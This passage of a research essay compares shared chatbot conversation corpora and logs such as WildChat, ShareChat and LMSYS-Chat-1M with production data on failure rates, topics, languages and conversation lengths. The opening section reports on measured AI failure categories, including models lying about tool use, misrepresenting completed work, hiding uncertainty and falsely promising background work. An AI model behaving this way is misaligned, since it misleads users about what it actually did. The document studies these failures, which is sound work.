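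The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.65. The rates span four orders of magnitude, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three can separate common failures from rare ones. But this wide range also makes the test easier, because a dataset could score fairly well just by showing that some failures are always rare and others always common.

Ranking the models on a single kind of failure is harder. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 18 of the categories and found an average rank correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and production, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With five models, that corresponds to roughly seven out of ten pairs in the right order. WildChat's prompts also revealed a behavior specific to GPT-5.1 Thinking, which called its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. This happened about as often as in production, although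 people wrote the prompts long before the model existed.

Six of the 19 categories involve *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a task in many steps. These include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to continue in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as those for the other 13. Since 95% of all estimates were within a factor of 11, a few extreme errors probably account for most of that difference. The calculator habit is also in this group, and the estimate from WildChat was accurate for GPT-5.1. An estimate for a tool-related failure may therefore be close or very wrong, and an outsider can't tell which.

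Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to judge some failures. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is unsurprising because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt.

### What the test does not cover

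Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat's prompts. They discarded the final replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in 2023 and 2024, so their result doesn't show that those replies reflect how chatbots answer today. If a 2025 shared corpus contains fewer refusals than WildChat's stored replies, the reason may be that the models changed.

Any earlier replies in a conversation stayed in place, so the new model had to continue a chat that an older one had begun. This made little difference to most of the sample, since about 67% of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. But users respond to what a chatbot writes, and newer chatbots invite different responses. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations at the end of 2022 and almost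 50% at the start of 2026. Old prompts will contain few messages that follow a chatbot's suggestion, whichever model writes the last reply.

The test is also weak evidence that the log's topics or lengths match ordinary use. A log with too many coding questions and too few health questions could have about the right overall failure rate if models fail equally often on both, or if the errors in the topic mix cancel out. Because the same model graded both sides, it could also miss the same kinds of failure in both, and the rates could agree but be too low.

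In a second experiment, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to report any misaligned behaviour in the replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes scenarios. The rank correlation was 0.973. This supports using WildChat to compare models, but it is not evidence that WildChat resembles ordinary use, because Petri's scenarios are not ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring a general level of quality and safety.

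No one appears to have published a test like this for a shared corpus. *sharetrawl* compares its rate of flagged content with ShareChat's, but two shared corpora can have similar rates that are both far from those in ordinary use. OpenAI could run the same test on ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations. If the errors were much larger than WildChat's, that would be the first direct measurement of how much sharing distorts failure rates. LMSYS-Chat-1M also seems to lack such a test, and WildChat's result doesn't establish that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use.

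### Who used the logged services

The evidence about WildChat's users is less favourable. Ai2 warns that its largely technical audience tilts the conversations towards subjects such as coding. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Jin and Thilakarathna, 2026) classified 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and found that most were about work. By contrast, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of messages on its consumer plans were not about work, according to Zu's summary of company reports. The two figures use different classifiers and units, and one covers a single country, but the gap is large and in the direction one would expect from Ai2's description.

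WildChat's users also rarely came back. Karnam and colleagues compared WildChat-4.8M with InVivoGPT, a collection of complete ChatGPT histories from 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The donors used their right under European data protection law to request their records from OpenAI, then shared them with the researchers for $5. They had written nearly all of their messages without knowing that researchers would read them.

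| | All of WildChat-4.8M | 300 regular WildChat users | 300 ChatGPT donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,743,336 | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Mean conversations per user | 1.8 | 418.3 | 460.8 |
| Mean exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean days between first and last use | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |
| Mean length of a conversation in hours | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16.6 |

Nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had only one conversation. These users account for about 2.5 million conversations, just over half of the corpus. WildChat has no accounts, so some of them were probably regular visitors whose IP address had changed. But much of the corpus clearly consists of isolated visits.

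The 95% figure comes from the larger release, WildChat-4.8M, while Sheahan and Carroll used the earlier one. The earlier release averages 5.1 conversations per IP address, compared with 1.8 per user in WildChat-4.8M. So most of the one-time users seem to have arrived later, and OpenAI's result may not apply to the larger release.

One-time visits matter because people write differently once they are used to a chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled on a small set of phrasings within their first few sessions, then reused them for all sorts of tasks. A log full of first visits therefore overrepresents the stage when people are still trying things out, although some of those visitors had surely used ChatGPT elsewhere.

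WildChat has few regular users. In 211,414 sessions that began with a request, Zhu and colleagues found only 2,032 people who had held at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. Those people supplied 59,017 of the sessions, or 28%. A researcher who keeps only returning users gets data that is closer to habitual use but depends on a small group.

The donors are not typical either. Karnam and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The donors were therefore bound to differ greatly from WildChat's one-time visitors. A fairer comparison is with the 837 WildChat users who met the same requirement. The middle column shows a random sample of 300 of them. These users had nearly as many conversations each as the donors, but their conversations were less than half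 as long.

Karnam and colleagues suggest that WildChat's users may have behaved differently because they knew researchers would see their chats, which is also Yan and colleagues' objection to chat logs. The comparison can't establish this because the datasets differ in other ways. The donors' records continue until January 2026, well after WildChat ends, and some of WildChat's "regular users" may be scripts. ChatGPT also lets users reopen old conversations, which likely explains why the average donated conversation lasted 16.6 hours. A few chats resumed weeks later would be enough to produce that mean.

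A ChatGPT export also includes a list of the conversations its owner has shared, and Karnam and colleagues offered donors another dollar for that file. With that list and the donated conversations, researchers outside the companies could compare shared conversations with unshared ones from the same people and calculate sharing rates directly. Three hundred people may not have shared enough conversations for precise results, and Karnam and colleagues keep the data private and plan to delete it, but a larger donation project could collect the same two files.

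### Company reports and other baselines

Companies use production data to report on how people use their chatbots, but outsiders can't check these reports. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that researchers collected with users' consent. It covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. According to Guo, the project found differences in use, both between models and within a single model, that company reports mostly missed.

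*AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent reports from two providers never mention erotic content, which is easy to find in WildChat. Zu found no estimate of political content in the providers' reports either. There is therefore no company figure for checking whether a shared corpus overrepresents either subject.

Production data may also have been filtered before it is analysed. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total but possibly as many as 13,000. Removing them would hardly change an estimate of how often people ask for help with spreadsheets, but it could exclude most of the harmful requests.

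Anthropic and academics collaborated on that study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside groups ran studies on Claude conversations, and says the company is considering how to expand it. Anthropic released aggregate data from each project, so others can compare totals but cannot run their own classifier on the text.

The AI Observatory doesn't depend on companies, but it can't show whether WildChat is representative, because it inherits the selection in each of its seven sources and is about a fortieth the size of WildChat's release of one million conversations. It is more useful for showing that use varies between chatbots, so "ordinary use" has to mean ordinary use of a particular product.

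Two other projects offer newer baselines for ChatGPT:

- *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is unrelated to the Australian study, collected complete exports from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It recruited them through Clickworker, a site for small paid jobs, and its estimates describe that group rather than the four countries' populations.
- Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million conversations that a volunteer panel in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures cover 65,689 adults, which works out at about 52 conversations each in a year. The donors to InVivoGPT averaged about 235 a year, so the Rutgers panel is probably closer to typical users.

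Health is the most common topic in both the Rutgers panel and InVivoGPT, at about one conversation in ten. The two studies recruited people in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence that neither recruitment method produced the figure. In the Rutgers data, questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break and decline again in summer. Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M from April to August, so it probably understates schoolwork compared with a full year, whoever its users were.

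### When a log is good enough

A log can serve as a baseline for a particular feature if the gap between the shared corpus and the log is larger than the log's likely error for that feature. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 0.5% of shared conversations and 0.05% of WildChat conversations. If the WildChat rate matches ordinary use, people are about ten times as likely to share a conversation with misbehavior as one without. If that rate is off by up to a factor of three, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 30, so people would still be more likely to share these conversations. If it is off by a factor of 11, the ratio could be as low as 0.9, which would mean people have no preference for sharing them.

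For failures in ordinary chat, then, a gap of less than threefold is almost no evidence about the effect of sharing. A gap of more than elevenfold is hard to attribute to WildChat's differences from ordinary use, and a gap between the two suggests but does not establish an effect of sharing. These thresholds apply only if the same model wrote the replies in both datasets, which usually requires generating new replies. WildChat is not a usable baseline for failures that involve tools, however large the gap.

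Nobody has measured WildChat's error for topics, lengths or other features of what users write. The best substitute is to compare the available baselines with one another. In Zu's figures for political content, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ far less from each other than from ShareChat, which is evidence that shared conversations really do differ from ordinary ones. A third baseline with a less technical audience would make this check stronger, since both logs attracted people interested in AI models and could be wrong in the same direction.

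Conversations in the logs are much shorter than those in the donated histories. WildChat-4.8M averages 1.7 exchanges per conversation, while the donated histories, which record the everyday conversations of 300 heavy ChatGPT users, average 6.0. The shared conversations in ShareChat fall in between, at about 4.6. A researcher who compared them only with WildChat would conclude that people share their longer conversations, while one who had only the donated histories could conclude that people share their shorter ones.

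## Comparing topics and languages

According to the published figures, users mostly wanted help with writing in WildChat, help with code in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and information in ShareChat. Some of this difference is probably real, but much of it comes from how each team counted.

### Three counts that measure different things

Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations and labelled the first user message of the English ones with a small model trained to imitate GPT-4's classifications. The model classified 61.9% of the messages as "assisting/creative writing", 13.6% as analysis or explaining decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual information and 6.1% as mathematical reasoning. Later messages weren't labelled, so a conversation that began with writing an email and then moved to debugging would count as writing.

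In 2024, two Washington Post reporters sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries into more everyday categories. According to Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, creative writing and roleplay came first (21%), followed by homework (18%), searches and similar questions (17%), work (15%) and coding (7%). The coding share is almost the same in both counts, but the writing share is two thirds lower in the reporters' count, presumably because they counted school essays as homework and business emails as work.

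Zheng and colleagues grouped user prompts by topic without predefined categories. They took the prompts, including follow-ups, from 100,000 random English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters. They converted each remaining prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then divided the prompts into 20 groups, and GPT-4 summarised the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each group.

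Five of the 20 clusters were about coding and software, and Zheng and colleagues report that these topics made up the majority of questions. That would require the five clusters to average more than 10% of the prompts each, more than twice the size of an average cluster, so "majority" may only mean that coding was the largest theme. The method may also overrepresent coding, because a long debugging session contributes many prompts and very short questions, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", are excluded.

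Yan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to classify every user message in ShareChat. Averaged over the five platforms, 39.6% of messages sought information, 19.0% were other or unknown, and 12.4% sought technical help. The share seeking information was 63.3% on Perplexity, 42.8% on Grok, 38.3% on Gemini and 34.2% on ChatGPT. The platform shares average to 39.6% only if each platform has equal weight, so Claude's 946 conversations count as much as ChatGPT's 102,740, and Perplexity, a search product, pulls the average up. Weighted by the number of exchanges, the figure would be about 36%. ChatGPT's 34.2% is the better figure to compare with WildChat or other ChatGPT data.

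### OpenAI's categories

ShareChat's categories come from a study of ChatGPT's production data by OpenAI and academic economists, published in 2025 by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. (It is called *How People Use ChatGPT*, the same title as the 2026 study of donated conversations from four countries.) Several later papers use the same 24 categories, in the same seven groups:

| Group | What it includes |
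|---|---|
| Writing | Editing, translation, summaries, personal messages, fiction |
| Practical Guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, health and self-care |
| Seeking Information | Specific facts, products to buy, recipes |
| Technical Help | Programming, calculation, data analysis |
| Self-Expression | Chitchat, relationships and personal reflection, role play |
| Multimedia | Creating or analysing images, other media |
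| Other/Unknown | Questions about the model, unclear requests |

According to Zu's summary of the study, Writing, Practical Guidance and Seeking Information together made up 77 to 80% of ChatGPT use. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, compared with about 7% in both WildChat counts, so the large share of coding in LMSYS-Chat-1M probably comes from the people who visit a site for testing models.

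The categories are hard to tell apart. In the instructions that Yan and colleagues gave their classifier, "How do black holes work?" is an example of tutoring and so belongs to Practical Guidance, while "What is regenerative agriculture?" belongs to Seeking Information. Replacing a flat tyre is Practical Guidance, but cooking salmon is Seeking Information. Two classifiers that draw these distinctions slightly differently could label many messages differently, even if they use the same categories.

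In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin had three recent models sort 200 conversations into the seven groups to measure how often the models disagreed. Cohen's kappa for each pair of models was between 0.58 and 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two models agree on a fifth of the conversations, these scores mean that each pair disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of them.

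Biswas and Lin also came closest to comparing topics across the two kinds of dataset. They used a single model to label the opening messages of the ShareChat and WildChat conversations in their study. A human check of 600 opening messages found that 82% of the model's "Writing" labels and 95% of its "Technical Help" labels were right. But they used the labels only as control variables and didn't report topic shares for either corpus, though rerunning their classifier could produce them.

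### Shared conversations contain little writing

The best available comparison is between ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI's figures for all ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, by Ma, Gero and colleagues, reproduces those figures. Writing is 28.1% of all use but only 10.6% of the messages in ShareChat's ChatGPT links, while Seeking Information is about 20% of all use and 34.2% of the shared messages. If sharing were the only difference between the two sets of figures, people would share writing requests about 0.3 times as readily as everything else, and requests for information about twice as readily.

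The classifier is unlikely to account for all of the gap in writing. Llama would have to miss more than 60% of all writing requests to turn 28.1% into 10.6%, and its labels matched human labels on 82 of 100 test messages. Those messages were all in English, though, and more than a third of ShareChat isn't. The age of ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations should increase their share of writing, because the links go back to May 2023. The donated histories in the 2026 *How People Use ChatGPT* show that writing and technical help dominated people's early non-work conversations, and that practical guidance and information seeking grew later.

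A newspaper analysis suggests a similar pattern. *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (De Vynck and Merrill, November 2025) covers English conversations that ChatGPT users had shared since June 2024. People classified 500 of them by topic, and OpenAI's models classified 2,000 using methods that OpenAI had described. Compared with OpenAI's study, the shared conversations included more factual look-ups, practical tasks and abstract discussion, so they must have included less of something else, most likely writing. The links came from the Internet Archive, as ShareChat's did, and many are probably the same. The analysis is therefore better evidence that ShareChat's classifier was roughly right than that other users behave the same way.

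People may share few chats in which ChatGPT writes something for them because they need only the finished text. Someone who asks for a cover letter sends the letter to the employer and has no use for a link to the chat, but an answer to a question can be worth sharing as it is. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### WildChat's own slant

The gap in writing would look even larger with WildChat as the baseline, because WildChat has an unusual amount of writing. Most of the evidence suggests that WildChat's topics are not representative of chatbot use, although the Post's 2024 article, as excerpted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, cites researchers who consider its conversations largely representative.

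Hicke and Tomlinson applied one set of subject labels to WildChat-4.8M and to Microsoft's private records of Bing Copilot, and compared users with similar levels of activity. These are the shares for the least active users:

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
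| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Copilot isn't typical either, because it was part of a search engine, which must explain some of the difference in travel and shopping. Its most active users are closer to WildChat's, but creative writing still makes up 6.4% of their use, compared with 14.9% for the most active WildChat users. So a researcher who found half as much fiction in a shared corpus as in WildChat couldn't conclude that people avoid sharing fiction.

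The Australian part of WildChat shows a similar slant when sorted into OpenAI's categories. Ma and colleagues found that users asked the chatbot to produce something in 74.8% of these conversations, compared with 39.8% of all ChatGPT use. Practical Guidance made up 14.7%, about half of OpenAI's figure of 28.8%. Writing made up 33.2%, only five points above OpenAI's figure.

One country doesn't represent the whole log, however. When Ma and colleagues ran the same classifier on samples from other countries, the share of conversations about work ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China, and was 51.0% in the United States. Two samples of WildChat with different mixes of countries could therefore differ by more than ShareChat and WildChat do, even though nobody in either sample chose to share their conversations.

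### Political opinions

Politics is the only subject that anyone has measured in all three corpora with the same method. Zu found that political conversations are several times as common in ShareChat as in the two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Much of the political use in WildChat is people dealing with official paperwork. Writing and processing documents make up 34.4% of its political messages. The two largest political topics are policy and government services, at 18.7% of political conversations each, while elections account for only 4.8%. Users state a position in 27.8% of ShareChat's political conversations, compared with 8.2% of WildChat's and 10.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's.

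Multiplying these shares by the prevalence of political content gives the share of all conversations in which a user states a political opinion. That share is about 0.3% for WildChat, 0.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.2% for ShareChat, which makes it about 19 times as high in ShareChat as in WildChat.

The nineteenfold gap is too large to attribute to classification errors, though the finer labels are unreliable (the classifier and human coders agreed on the purpose of a political message only 64% of the time). Some of the gap surely comes from Grok's place on X. After Zu adjusted for model group, language, conversation length and political topic, ShareChat's political conversations were still 11.8 percentage points more likely than WildChat's to include expressive use, such as giving an opinion or arguing. This may be because people like to share conversations in which they take a stand, or because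 people with strong opinions are more likely to share.

### Emotional conversations

De Vynck and Merrill found that about 10% of the shared ChatGPT conversations were emotional. They counted conversations in which people discussed their feelings, asked the chatbot about its beliefs or emotions, or addressed it romantically or by a nickname. Roughly 10% or more were abstract musings on subjects such as politics, theoretical physics or the nature of reality. It is unclear from the article how much the two groups overlap.

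OpenAI has no exactly equivalent figure. Its closest category is Self-Expression, which makes up 7.5% of all ChatGPT use in the data that Ma and colleagues reproduce. That category includes greetings and games, which the Post would not have counted as emotional, and leaves out questions about the chatbot itself, which the Post partly counted. OpenAI also sorts messages by intent, and "expressing" made up 11% of messages in the 2025 study and 18.1% in the later data. The 10% in shared conversations is therefore higher than the Self-Expression figure and lower than both "expressing" figures.

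With a sample of 2,000, the Post's 10% is uncertain by a little over one percentage point, so sampling error is a smaller problem than the definitions. De Vynck and Merrill also don't list emotional talk among the things they found more often than OpenAI had. People may well share some tender or strange conversations because they are striking and hide others because they are private, and these tendencies could cancel out. This evidence doesn't show whether shared corpora contain too much or too little emotional conversation.

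A log can even contain more self-expression than shared links do. In the Australian part of WildChat, Self-Expression made up 16.7% overall, more than twice OpenAI's figure. Its share stayed mostly below 10% through 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people used ChatGPT for more things as they grew familiar with it. But such a fast change among one country's users of a free service could equally come from a few heavy users or a script, and the greetings and chitchat in this category average barely more than one exchange per conversation.

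Public posts about AI are less direct evidence of use than shared conversations, because they contain only people's accounts of uses they thought worth writing about. In 2025, Marc Zao-Sanders published a ranking of uses of generative AI in Harvard Business Review, with "therapy and companionship" in first place. *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* points out that the ranking drew mainly on Reddit and was published without a methodology, and that OpenAI's study found quite different results. People who reword emails with ChatGPT every day have little reason to post about it. The ranking may reflect which uses matter most to people, but it can't show how common they are.

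### Languages

The share of English varies widely within each kind of corpus:

| Corpus | Kind | English | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Log | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| ShareChat | Shared | 61.8% | under 3% | under 3% |
| WildChat | Log | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% |

Zhao and colleagues measured language by exchange in the other three corpora, while Yan and colleagues reported it by conversation for ShareChat. In the Post's collection, which is also a shared sample, about 47,000 of the 93,268 conversations, or half, were mainly in English. The shared datasets therefore range from 50% to 92% English, and the logs from 53% to 78%. These ranges overlap so much that sharing can't be the main influence on the language mix.

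WildChat has its Chinese and Russian conversations largely because it offered a free version of ChatGPT that required no account. This made it popular in places where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, including Russia (15.6% of users by IP address), mainland China (10.0%) and Hong Kong (4.6%). The mix of languages in WildChat therefore reflects where people lacked easy access to ChatGPT, as well as who uses chatbots.

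Russian's share of ShareGPT rounds to 0.00%, which means that fewer than 17 of the 330,239 exchanges were in Russian. That is hard to believe of a worldwide browser extension, even if few Russians had ChatGPT accounts. Someone probably removed most of the non-English exchanges before Zhao and colleagues measured their copy. If so, the 92% figure for English describes that copy, not the people who used the extension.

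Japanese makes up 18.0% of ShareChat, which is harder to explain because only 1.9% of WildChat's users were in Japan. The two figures imply that people share Japanese conversations about 11 times as readily as others, but the true ratio is probably lower. People in Japan could use ChatGPT directly and had less reason to visit WildChat, so 1.9% probably understates the share of Japanese in ordinary use. The Internet Archive may also have saved links from a few Japanese sites more thoroughly than links from elsewhere. *Sharetrawl*'s record of link sources could show whether the Japanese links cluster on particular sites.

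Counts of languages are much less informative than each language's share of a dataset. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages with one detector, and Zhao and colleagues found 65 with another. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts, and such a rule can remove dozens of languages from a total. Languages other than English make up 38% of ShareChat and 47% of the earlier WildChat release. Yan and colleagues nevertheless describe ShareChat as more diverse and better balanced than earlier datasets because it has 95 languages, compared with 76 in the larger WildChat release.

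### WildChat's coverage test

Topic shares depend on the categories researchers choose. Zhao and colleagues also compared datasets without using categories, by testing how well a model trained on one dataset's prompts could predict the prompts in another.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2, in its 7-billion-parameter version, on each dataset, using only the first user message of each conversation. Each model trained on 70% of its dataset, and the remaining 30% served for testing. They then gave every model the test prompts from all the datasets and measured its average *negative log-likelihood*:

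NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigns every token a probability of 1 in 8 scores 2.08, and one that assigns 1 in 16 scores 2.77. A lower score means the model predicted the prompts better. Dataset A "covers" dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's prompts well.

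The model trained on WildChat predicted prompts from ShareGPT and from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote, better than any model except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. Zhao and colleagues also made two-dimensional plots of the embeddings of 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset. WildChat's points overlapped almost perfectly with those of the other datasets and spread into areas where the others had none.

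This suggests that most prompts published through ShareGPT are of kinds that WildChat also contains, so the two datasets differ more in the proportions of each kind than in which kinds they include. The test has two weaknesses, though. An average over all prompts can hide a rare kind that the model predicts badly, and many people use shared corpora to find rare kinds. The result also depends on dataset size, since a model trained on more prompts usually predicts better, whichever dataset they come from.

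A dataset can also cover the same topics as another without having them in the same proportions. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a dataset of a million are about cooking, compared with half of those in another dataset. A model trained on the first may still predict the second's recipes quite well, because the first contains 10,000 cooking examples. WildChat could therefore pass the test even if its proportions differ from those of ShareGPT or of ordinary use. The result is still useful to someone who needs prompts like ShareGPT's with a record of consent, because they can probably find most of them in WildChat and choose the proportions themselves.

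## Comparing conversation lengths

ShareGPT and ShareChat have more exchanges per conversation than LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, but WildChat has the longest user messages. ShareChat has by far the longest replies.

| Corpus | Kind | Mean exchanges per conversation | Mean tokens per user message | Mean tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | 3.51 | 94 | 348 |
| ShareChat | Shared | 4.62 | 135 | 1,115 |
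| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Log | 2.02 | 70 | 216 |
| WildChat, first release | Log | 2.54 | 296 | 441 |
| WildChat-4.8M, open version | Log | 1.61 | 1,993 | 520 |

The figures for ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M come from Yan and colleagues, and the others from Zhao and colleagues. ShareChat's token figures seem to weight every conversation equally, regardless of length, because the five platforms' figures match the totals only under that weighting. Multiplying 4.62 exchanges by 1,115 tokens therefore doesn't give the average amount of reply text per conversation.

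The median conversation has two exchanges in ShareChat and one in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, so the medians are closer together than the means. Much of the gap between the means comes from a minority of long conversations. Some ShareChat conversations have hundreds of exchanges, while only 3.7% of conversations in the first WildChat release have more than ten.

### How sharing favours long conversations

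Users decide whether to share a conversation after they have had it. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert ounces to grams has little to share, but ten exchanges may have produced a travel plan or an argument worth posting. Suppose each exchange has a 1% chance of producing something the user wants to share. Users would share 1% of chats with one exchange, about 3% of those with three, and 9.6% of those with ten. The sharing rate is nearly proportional to length, even though users in this example have no preference for long chats.

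Now suppose the sharing rate is exactly proportional to length, and chats come in three lengths:

| Exchanges | Share of all chats | Relative sharing rate | Share × rate | Share of shared chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 40% |

The mean over all chats is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5 exchanges. Among shared chats, it is 0.24 × 1 + 0.36 × 3 + 0.40 × 10 = 5.3, and the median rises from 1 to 3. In general, if sharing is proportional to length,

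mean among shared chats = m + v/m,

where m is the mean over all chats and v is the variance. Here v is 7.05, which gives 2.5 + 2.8 = 5.3. Sharing would change nothing if all chats had the same length, and it exaggerates length most when lengths vary widely, as they do in chatbot use.

WildChat and ShareChat allow a rough check of whether people share conversations in proportion to their length. In the first WildChat release, 100 average conversations contain 254 exchanges, and 59 of those conversations have only one. The other 41 contain the remaining 195 exchanges, or 77% of the total, so under proportional sharing 77% of shared chats would have more than one exchange. By Zu's count, only 54% of ShareChat's do. In the later WildChat release, 84 of 100 conversations have one exchange and the total is only 161, so the same calculation gives 48%. Proportional sharing is therefore roughly right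 if the later release represents ordinary use, but it predicts far too many chats with more than one exchange if the first release does.

### Other explanations for the gap

The two WildChat releases differ so much in average length because conversations became shorter during collection. The full version of WildChat-4.8M averages 1.7 exchanges per conversation. If it contains the whole first release, the 3.7 million conversations added later average about 1.5. Free access without an account makes it easy for people to ask one question and leave, and scripts can open a new conversation for every text.

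Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are short partly because many of the site's visitors came to compare models. Zheng and colleagues also list a separate set of 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, which average only 1.2 exchanges, presumably because many visitors were satisfied after one vote.

Production data can help show whether short conversations are peculiar to these free services. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, analysed a day of requests to chatbot services run by Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. Of those requests, 54% were the first in their conversation, so the average conversation had about 1.9 exchanges (1 ÷ 0.54). That is close to the average in the logs and well below the average in the shared corpora.

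However, Wang and colleagues also report that another request followed about half of opening requests and 80% of later ones, which would imply an average of 3.5 requests per conversation, the same as ShareGPT's mean. Those rates are probably simple averages over several types of request, so I trust the direct count more.

One-off questions can't explain all of the difference in conversation length between ShareChat and WildChat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* covered only conversations in which the user replied at least once, and ShareChat's conversations still had about twice as many pairs on average as WildChat's.

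Conversation length also varies by chatbot. ShareChat's conversations average 5.28 exchanges on ChatGPT, 4.92 on Gemini, 4.49 on Claude and 3.69 on Grok, but only 1.41 on Perplexity. The Perplexity conversations are shorter than WildChat's, even though users shared them. A search chatbot can give an answer worth sharing in one exchange. Without Perplexity, ShareChat's mean would be 5.07, so a change in the mix of platforms could move the average by half an exchange even if people's sharing habits stayed the same.

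Reply length depends mainly on the answering model. Users shared the conversations in both ShareGPT and ShareChat, yet ShareChat's replies are about three times as long. They come from newer models, and more of ShareChat's text is in languages that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into many tokens. The first WildChat release has models similar to ShareGPT's, but its replies are longer than ShareGPT's. If people preferred to share long answers, we would expect the opposite. Language again explains some of the difference. The short replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come mostly from Vicuna and other open models of 2023.

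User messages in WildChat-4.8M have a mean length of 1,993 tokens and a standard deviation of 8,800, more than four times the mean, which suggests that a few very long messages raise the mean far above the typical length. For example, if 95% of messages had 100 tokens and 5% had 38,000, the mean would be about 1,995 and the standard deviation about 8,260. People are unlikely to type 38,000 tokens, so the longest messages are probably pasted documents or text that a program submitted.

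Both kinds of data may include incomplete conversations. A shared page may leave out anything the user added to the chat after creating the link. In WildChat, one conversation became two shorter ones wherever Zhao and colleagues failed to match its exchanges. Both errors make conversations look shorter than they were. Nobody has published an estimate of either, so they could widen or narrow the measured gap in length.

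### ShareGPT as a test load

Mistaking one kind of data for another causes practical problems for engineers who work on *serving software*, which runs a language model and handles requests from many users at once. They test it by replaying a *load*, a stream of requests with set lengths and arrival times. In 2023, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* introduced a serving program called vLLM and tested it with lengths from ShareGPT and from Alpaca, a set of instructions generated by GPT-3.5. ShareGPT's prompts were 8.4 times as long as Alpaca's on average, and its replies 5.8 times as long, making it the more demanding test. Neither dataset had arrival times, so the vLLM team generated them at random.

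*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes combining a dataset such as ShareGPT with separate arrival times as the de facto approach. Engineers still used ShareGPT in 2026, but with different length limits. *TeDiServe* (2026) dropped samples of more than 4,096 tokens, while *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) allowed up to 16,384. The mean prompt was nearly twice as long in the second paper.

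Two studies provide figures for real traffic. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) summarises public records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and the Chinese chatbot Kimi. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests made to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Load | Input tokens, median | Input tokens, mean | Reply tokens, median | Reply tokens, mean |
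|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, up to 4,096 tokens | 28 | 140 | 224 | 264 |
| ShareGPT, up to 16,384 tokens | Not given | 267 | Not given | 311 |
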